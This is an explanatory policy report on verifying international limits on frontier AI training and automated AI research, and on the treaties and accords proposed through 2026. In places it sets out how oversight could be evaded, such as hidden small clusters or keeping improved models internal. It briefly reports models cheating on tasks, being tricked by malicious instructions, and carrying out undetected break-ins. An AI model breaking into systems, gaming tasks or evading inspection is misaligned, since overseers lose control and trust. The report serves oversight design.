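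The calculation changes with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which are now common in data centres and a little over twice as fast as the H100. The table assumes that each Blackwell chip does 9 × 10^14 useful operations a second and draws 2 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling. The last two rows also assume that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third within a year, a rate that Scher and Thiergart cite.

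| Training run | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 100 days | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| Blackwell, 100 days | 13,000 | 26 MW |
| Blackwell, 300 days | 4,300 | 9 MW |
| Blackwell, 100 days, a year from now | 4,300 | 9 MW |
| Blackwell, 300 days, a year from now | 1,400 | 3 MW |

A state willing to train slowly could already fit the training run into one building that satellites might miss. In a year, the run might need only a few rows of racks in an ordinary data centre.

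A state training secretly on a cluster small enough to hide would not get a frontier model. Baker and colleagues noted in 2025 that frontier development was already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips. A cluster of 100,000 Blackwell chips would draw about 200 megawatts. Verification can probably stop a state from secretly overtaking the leaders by training on a much larger scale, but it is much less likely to stop a state from secretly reaching a fixed level of AI capability. That likelihood will fall every year.

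Governments could slow the decline by registering new chips now. If they track every chip from the factory, they will have to search only for chips sold before tracking began, which will wear out or become outdated. Each year without a register adds to the number of untracked chips they will have to look for later.

### Why limits on AI research are harder to verify

A large training run needs many chips working together for weeks, but a limit on recursive self-improvement (RSI), or on the automated research that could lead to it, has to cover activities that are much easier to disguise.

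The same chips can answer customers' questions in the morning and run AI systems that do research in the afternoon. Both jobs are inference, so slow data links would not prevent the research, and power readings would do little to distinguish them. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to know what the model was writing and for whom. That could mean reading customers' private conversations, or trusting another AI system to read them and report only violations.

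Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that size. By one measure, the innovations took around 10^21 operations, a hundred-thousandth of the number in the training run above. The results of the research can also be very small, perhaps a few hundred lines of code that a person can carry out of the building on a memory stick.

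Some features of AI research make it easier to police. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at full scale, so a secret project would eventually need more chips to learn which of its ideas worked. Scher estimates that only tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier. If governments made this research a crime, he expects research effort to fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative.

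Those advantages would shrink as AI took over the research. Governments can watch or interview people with rare skills, but anyone with the weights of an AI system that does research can copy it, and smaller models run on ordinary computers. However, closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people.

Scher lists 28 possible methods, though he doubts that some are desirable. Companies could register research plans in advance, and an AI system could scan their code and report only suspected violations to inspectors. At least five employees from different divisions could regularly sign statements that no forbidden work was under way. Inspectors could also test a company's models for improvements that its declared training doesn't explain. Such testing could reveal the results of secret research wherever it took place, but a company could evade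 it by keeping the improved model to itself.

Narrow rules would be easier to verify than a general limit on research. For instance, with a waiting period for new models, inspectors could use the hash of a new model's weights to check whether the model had run on the chips used for research. They would not have to decide what counts as research on RSI. They would still need a record of everything the chips ran, and they would miss a copy of the model on chips they didn't know about.

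### Evaluators, whistleblowers and trade secrets

People inside a company can notice things that sensors can't detect, such as a change in what the research agents are working on. In November Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, the independent assessors he wants inside every frontier company. He also wrote that a White House accord had called for similar steps across the industry.

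More than 200 experts have signed a set of minimum conditions for evaluators' access. Evaluators need firm conditions because they have access only with the company's permission. A company could let them into its offices but withhold its newest model, send a manager to every interview, or end the arrangement after a critical report. METR's study of Anthropic went well beyond earlier outside reviews, but Anthropic could still redact what METR published.

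An inspector with legal powers is in a stronger position. Scher points to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept full-time resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978. A plant's operator can't remove an inspector over findings it dislikes. Embedded evaluators could come to play a similar role if a law gave them the right to enter, see unreleased models and report to the government without the company's consent.

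Whistleblowers can reveal what a company hides from evaluators. American financial regulators pay them 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and have paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Under an international agreement, whistleblowers might also need asylum for themselves and their families.

The chance that someone reports a violation depends heavily on how many people know about it. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, according to Baker and colleagues. If each had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. With a team of 20, it would be 18%. But people influence each other, and a company or state that intended to cheat would choose loyal staff, so the true chances could be much lower. Automated research would make small teams more common. Developers could train AI systems to report violations, but a company or state that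 intended to cheat would try to remove that training.

All these methods risk exposing trade secrets. An evaluator who understands a company's training methods could take them to a competitor, and a foreign inspector could be a spy. Governments and companies therefore have good reasons to resist access as well as bad ones, and an outsider often can't tell which reasons explain a refusal.

One remedy is to limit the information inspectors can take away. They could run an agreed test on secure computers that report only a pass or a fail. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic. An AI auditor could investigate more flexibly and, unlike a human inspector, have its memory wiped afterwards. But both sides would have to trust the auditor, and current models cheat on some tasks and can be tricked by malicious instructions.

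### How arms-control inspection compares

Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty as evidence that rivals can verify limits on a complex technology. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1987 and had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. Inspectors counted missiles at declared bases, watched their destruction and made short-notice visits. Each side also kept inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants for 13 years.

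Like missiles, AI chips are physical objects that come from a few known factories, so inspectors could watch the gates of a chip plant much as American inspectors watched those of a Soviet missile plant. That plant made a permitted missile whose first stage looked like that of a banned one, so the inspectors used X-ray equipment to tell them apart without opening every container. AI inspectors would face a similar problem if they had to check what a chip was computing without seeing the code.

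An AI agreement would be harder to verify than a missile treaty in most respects. The INF Treaty banned a class of missile, so finding a single one proved a violation. An AI agreement would leave millions of chips in legal use, and whether there was a violation would depend on how they were used. Better software can also make an existing chip more dangerous, whereas a missile's range stays the same after it leaves the factory. Anthropic adds that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos and that anyone who secretly continued during a pause could take the lead.

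Anthropic also says that such regimes took decades to build. The experience and trust behind them did take decades, but INF inspections began less than seven months after the treaty was signed. A government that wanted chip inspections could probably start counting declared chips about as quickly, but secure monitoring hardware would take longer.

Arms control has also depended on more than formal inspection. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which cannot refuse, but Scher points out that no country has ever used this right. It may deter cheating even if nobody uses it, or governments may avoid using it because they fear the political damage of accusing another state and finding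 nothing.

Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended in 2001, although its missile ban had no end date. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and by then the treaty no longer gave either side the right to inspect. The United States withdrew in 2019. An AI agreement whose inspection rights expired before its limits did would face the same problem sooner, because its inspectors would also have to keep up with chips and algorithms that change every year.

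## Building an international arrangement

Inspectors can check only what governments have agreed to let them check, and no agreement on frontier AI yet lets them do so in both the United States and China. An arrangement that could restrain dangerous AI research would have to meet five requirements:

- The states that matter take part. These are at least the United States and China, whose companies lead the field, and preferably the countries that supply the chips.
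- Members share a threshold, so that a limit applies to all of them at the same level of danger.
- Independent assessors have access to the models and to the people who build them.
- Members can verify that the others are keeping to the rules.
- Crossing the threshold has a consequence that everyone knows in advance.

| Arrangement | States that matter | Common threshold | Access for assessors | Verification | Consequence |
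|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits, 2023 to 2026 | Both powers signed at Bletchley | Promised in 2024, never agreed | Voluntary | None | Companies' own promises |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Nearly all, but the US opposed the panel | None | No right of access | None | None |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Neither the US nor China | Requested | Requested | Requested | A meeting of states |
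| White House Accord | The US and six companies | None across borders | Auditors hired by the companies | Audits | None in law |
| US-China dialogue | Both | None announced | None announced | None announced | None announced |
| Paris Call | Neither the US nor China | None | "Where appropriate" | Promised in general terms | Shutdown mechanisms, but no trigger |
| EU AI Act | EU members, and foreign companies that sell there | 10^25 operations in training | The Commission can demand it | By the Commission | Fines or withdrawal from the market |

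The EU's law meets the most requirements, but its threshold triggers duties to test and report, and a company can avoid many of these duties by keeping a model for its own research. The US-China dialogue includes the right states but has almost no public content.

On 10 November, one day after signing the Paris Call, Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for AI-driven acceleration. No international text required the company to admit inspectors or slow down, or required any government to respond.

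### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but the declaration imposed no duties on them.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety policies with thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Separately, 27 countries and the EU said they would work out shared thresholds for severe risks before the next summit. China attended but did not join that commitment.

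That next summit, in Paris in February 2025, focused on investment and adoption and produced no shared thresholds. China signed the closing statement, but the United States and Britain refused. By the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, much of the attention had shifted to who benefits from AI. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, warned there that AI could deepen inequality without urgent guardrails (Sharma, 2026, *UN rights chief*).

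The United Nations started later and included more countries. In September 2024 its members committed to creating a scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against. Governments held the first Dialogue in Geneva in July, and the second is due in New York in May 2027, according to UN India's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*.

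António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, values the panel because it gives all countries the same evidence, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). But the panel has no right to companies' internal data, and the evidence that METR found most informative at Anthropic never became public. A panel that reads only published material will usually learn of an acceleration late. The Dialogue's weakness is that governments can attend without promising anything. The *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* from the IHRB, a human rights institute, asked for "coordinated, measurable commitments" instead of aspirational statements.

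### Three appeals in September 2026

On 7 September, Türk told the UN Human Rights Council that a handful of men held almost unlimited power over AI. He asked the states that host AI development and its supply chains to agree on red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*).

A week later Türk sent an open letter to governments and AI developers. He called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient", according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). He put the main duty on the few governments that host frontier companies and can compel them to act. He wanted these governments to require reports of serious incidents, verify what the companies' AI can do, and make the companies check its effects on human rights. He also urged the United States and China to align their rules so that neither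 would weaken them to get ahead. According to Brakel, the letter also asked for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement (RSI). Türk has no power to enforce these requests.

The leaders of Norway and Finland headed the signatures on "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", published on 21 September. It makes three requests:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators.
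2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make expertise and trusted evaluation available in every region.
3. UN members should explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

The version on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland has signatures from the European Commission and 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Three days later, AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) put the total at more than 27 heads of state and government. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed at publication, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

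The third request is the closest a large group of governments has come to asking for everything an effective arrangement needs. But the leaders asked only that states "explore" the institution, which would respond to a crossed threshold by holding a meeting. They also asked for testing before deployment, which might not cover a model that a company uses only to build its successor.

On 24 September three civil society groups, AI Safety Connect, CeSIA and The Future Society, issued a more demanding text. They objected that companies "set, measure, and judge their own limits" on RSI, and asked governments to turn those limits into a common threshold that independent assessors would verify. An authority would make developers show that their most capable systems are safe, including systems they use internally. Auditors would decide what to test and could publish their findings without permission.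 Governments would build the capacity to respond together to a crisis, including ways to shut systems down.

This would meet more of the requirements than the leaders' text. However, negotiators would struggle to merge OpenAI's fivefold speed limit with Anthropic's doubling. METR estimates that Anthropic is close to a doubling but far from a fivefold acceleration.

### The White House Accord and the talks with China

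President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI that same week, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). On 29 September he signed a domestic agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. "Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for all AI.

The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The accord leaves room for Congress to turn the commitments into law, according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

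The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX had urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to continue at full speed. All five companies signed the accord, which suggests that it contains little about the pace of AI development.

The accord now has deadlines, which most of the international texts lack. Reuters reported in December that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. Auditors may hesitate to criticise the companies that hire them, but the accord covers American companies that no foreign government could easily inspect.

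Trump objects to international schemes but has dealt with China directly. Axios reported that after a summit in September, the US announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping then discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's column *The AI arms race has a new front* reports that Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

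US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Without a text, neither side can accuse the other of breaking the agreement. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike, or only that someone turns the system on.

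China's wording is close to that of the September Call, which says that AI must remain under human "direction, oversight and control". The signers and the governments that stayed away therefore agree on the principle, but they disagree about numerical limits, inspections and rights to intervene.

### The Paris Call and the one-year goal

President Macron of France brought governments and companies together on 9 November. Published lists of signatories to the resulting Paris Call differ. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) names nine governments, among them Britain, France and Japan, which had not signed the September Call. It also names nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The Canadian government's list, as reported in Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*,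 has six governments, ten companies and four civil society or research groups. That list was still open to new signatures, which may explain some of the difference. Google and Meta did not sign.

The commitments fall under three headings: a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks, responsibility for everyone involved in AI, and shared information about incidents. Developers promised mechanisms to shut down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". This is an advance on the September Call, which did not explicitly cover either stage.

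The Paris text is weaker on testing. The September signers wanted mandatory testing before deployment, whereas developers in Paris agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The text is weaker still on incidents, where its signers recognised only the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They did promise secure channels for whistleblowers and a public repository of non-sensitive test methods and results.

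*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports CeSIA's complaint that the text lacks teeth. The complaint seems fair, because a company can build a shutdown mechanism and never use it. The text doesn't specify when it must.

Two weeks later, at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres asked UN members to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he asked the Security Council for common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to evaluate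 and verify their risks.

Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the goal. The Dialogue in May falls about halfway through the year. Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 offers another opportunity, since Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use it to broker a global AI agreement. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reports that the British government hopes to take international standards for AI to the G20. The group includes the United States, China and India, none of which signed either the September Call or the Paris Call.

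### Six kinds of institution

A scientific panel is the easiest part of an international arrangement to start because the UN already has one. Guterres and most UN members back it. To warn governments in time, the panel would need confidential data from companies, perhaps through national agencies that already test models.

A standards body would decide how to test a model and what counts as a pass. The Paris signers want to build on the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies whose members include the United States and Britain. Governments could begin by accepting each other's test results. Aviation shows that standards can be enforced without an international police force. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets the standards, and if another country's regulator falls short, the United States stops that country's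 airlines from adding American routes. Governments could close their markets to AI from countries that don't enforce agreed tests.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the usual model for an inspectorate. Guterres spoke favourably in 2023 of an AI agency inspired by it, and the September signers asked states to explore a body with similar functions. Such a body would need a founding agreement, a right of entry and inspectors with security clearance.

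An international arrangement would probably not need an enormous staff. METR's team at Anthropic amounted to two and a half full-time people, so teams of that size at ten companies would need about 25. Sending four inspectors to each of the world's roughly 500 large data centres for a week, four times a year, would take about 180 more if each inspector worked 45 weeks a year. For comparison, the IAEA has a few hundred inspectors.

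More importantly, the comparison fails because an AI inspectorate would have to fully inspect the most powerful countries, where the most dangerous work takes place. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires full inspections only of members without nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civilian sites to open. Enforcement would also be hard. The IAEA reports violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. The system has failed even against a much weaker state, as when North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later.

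A club of willing states could begin without either power. The signers of the September Call are the obvious founders, and AI Safety Connect has asked them to open negotiations on thresholds and on an authority to verify them. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants every country to exclude companies that can't meet basic safety requirements. A company that earned a quarter of its revenue in member states could lose that revenue by refusing an inspection. Most companies would probably accept an inspection, but one that believed it was months from superintelligence might refuse.

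The club would also have leverage through the chip supply chain. The Netherlands, which signed both calls, is home to ASML, and a threat to withhold its chipmaking machines would get attention in Washington and Beijing. Withholding them would not affect the millions of chips already in use, though, and the United States could retaliate, since ASML depends on American parts.

A US-China agreement could cover most frontier development with only two signatures. In June, Anthropic argued that rivals would race ahead if a single company stopped, and that a real pause would need companies in several countries, above all the US and China, to stop together (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI models could escape human control, warns Anthropic*). Brakel wants governments to invest now in hardware that could verify such a deal. The dialogue gives the two governments a place to start, but they would still need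 a written text and a first subject narrow enough to check. Other countries would have to accept whatever the two agreed.

The most complete proposal is the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the European threshold, while letting people keep using existing models. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the training limit, which helps explain why the treaty could exempt smaller groups.

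The draft addresses every requirement, including the consequence for a state that persists with dangerous development. Members could act against that state, if necessary by disabling its data centres. This threat carries the same risk of war as any other threat of sabotage. The arrangement could begin only if the leaders of both powers believed that superintelligence threatened their own survival, and neither government has acted as if it does.

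### Diplomacy at AI's pace

Governments began discussing autonomous weapons at the UN in 2013, four years before researchers published the neural network design behind today's language models. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to start developing rules. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, from The Science Diplomat, reports that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. The UN forum works by consensus, so any member can hold up an agreement.

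Other agreements took far less time. The table shows how long several of them took and how much AI's time horizon would grow in that many months at the two doubling rates used for assessments.

| Diplomatic step | Time | Growth if horizons double every 4 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, from the Chernobyl disaster to entry into force | 6 months | 2.8x | 1.8x |
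| US-Soviet hotline, from the Cuban missile crisis to signature | 8 months | 4x | 2.2x |
| Guterres's goal for a framework | 12 months | 8x | 3.3x |
| UN scientific panel, from commitment to approval of its members | 17 months | 19x | 5.4x |
| Time for experts to draft rules on autonomous weapons | 24 months | 64x | 11x |
| IAEA, from President Eisenhower's proposal to its founding | 43 months | 1,700x | 71x |

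The largest numbers are not reliable forecasts, since few trends last that long, but even the smaller ones are a problem for negotiators. If a framework sets a threshold by task length and takes a year to come into effect, models could by then do tasks three to eight times as long. Members would need a way to update the threshold without reopening the treaty, for instance by letting a technical committee revise it every few months unless a majority objected.

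Shocks prompted some of the fastest international agreements. Chernobyl and the Cuban missile crisis persuaded governments to take seriously dangers they had previously tolerated. The break-ins of summer 2026 had a similar but weaker effect, and the September signers mentioned such incidents in their text. Diplomats could draft an agreement now rather than in the weeks after a worse incident.

Campaigners' deadlines have not made governments move faster. The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025) reported an appeal for governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. By early December, governments had not agreed on them.

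### Starting with incidents

Neither the hotline nor the nuclear accident convention required a country to give up a weapon or close a reactor. Each government agreed to warn its rival because it wanted to be warned in return.

A first agreement on AI could be similarly modest. It would define a serious incident, set a deadline for reporting it, name a contact in each country who is available at any hour, and specify what the first message should contain. The US-China channel could become such an agreement if the two governments wrote down these details, and other countries could join later. The September Call, the Paris Call and Guterres's proposals all favour sharing reports, so the principle needs little further negotiation.

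The summer's accidents suggest that reports would be useful. Anthropic began searching its records two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and quickly found break-ins by its own models. An agreed deadline for reports would let other companies begin such searches without waiting for a rival to go public.

Reporting is limited to incidents that someone has noticed, and one of Anthropic's break-ins went unnoticed for about seven months. Governments will also withhold some information. A full report on the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found would have shown a rival's intelligence service where to look. And a warning channel gains time only if someone acts on the warnings.

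Governments could cooperate on testing methods next, since two governments can run the same test on their own models and compare results without showing each other the weights. They could also begin counting chips before any treaty is in force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is still not in force because several of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so, but its monitoring stations already operate and have detected North Korea's nuclear tests.

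### Sovereignty, rivalry and exclusion

Some object on grounds of sovereignty that no government should let foreigners decide what its companies may build. Trump's rejection of international schemes reflects this view, and China has long opposed outside interference too. A treaty would also need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, which refused to ratify the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999. Türk answered that "No country can govern this technology alone". Countries without frontier companies already bear risks that foreign executives choose for them, so leaving everything to national governments doesn't protect everyone's sovereignty. As a practical compromise, national agencies could inspect their own companies by common methods, with foreign inspectors checking only a sample.

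Competition with China would make a fair rule hard to write even if verification were perfect. Letting each country use 15% of its compute for capabilities research would preserve America's roughly ninefold lead in compute, while giving each the same absolute amount would eliminate it. Each government therefore has a reason to reject the version the other would prefer. China might accept a percentage in return for looser controls on chip exports, but Washington sees those controls as protecting its lead.

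Poorer countries have a different complaint, which is that they are left out. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report from a United Nations advisory body, argued for a global approach and found that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent international efforts on AI governance. A group of rich states could worsen this exclusion by setting rules that other countries must follow to buy AI, while keeping the experts who understand those rules.

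Participants at Bridgetown proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies pay for shared regional pools of chips. A pool of 1,000 H100s at $30,000 each would cost $30 million, plus buildings and power. A training run of 10^26 operations would take about eight years on such a pool, so it would not create a new frontier competitor, but a region's scientists could use it to test and adapt open models. Access to the pools would also give countries a reason to join the arrangement. Similarly, the IAEA has long combined inspections with help in using nuclear technology for medicine and farming.

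Sceptics doubt that voluntary commitments change what companies do, and the results of the Seoul commitments partly support this view. Many companies published safety policies, but Stelling and colleagues gave even the best of them low scores. The commitments therefore produced documents that outsiders could examine and criticise, but not strong limits. Legislators can later make such documents binding, as California and New York have begun to do.

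The White House Accord will soon provide more evidence. A company can meet the 31 December deadline simply by signing a contract with an auditor. A much better sign would be an auditor publishing a finding that embarrassed the company and still getting access to its next model.
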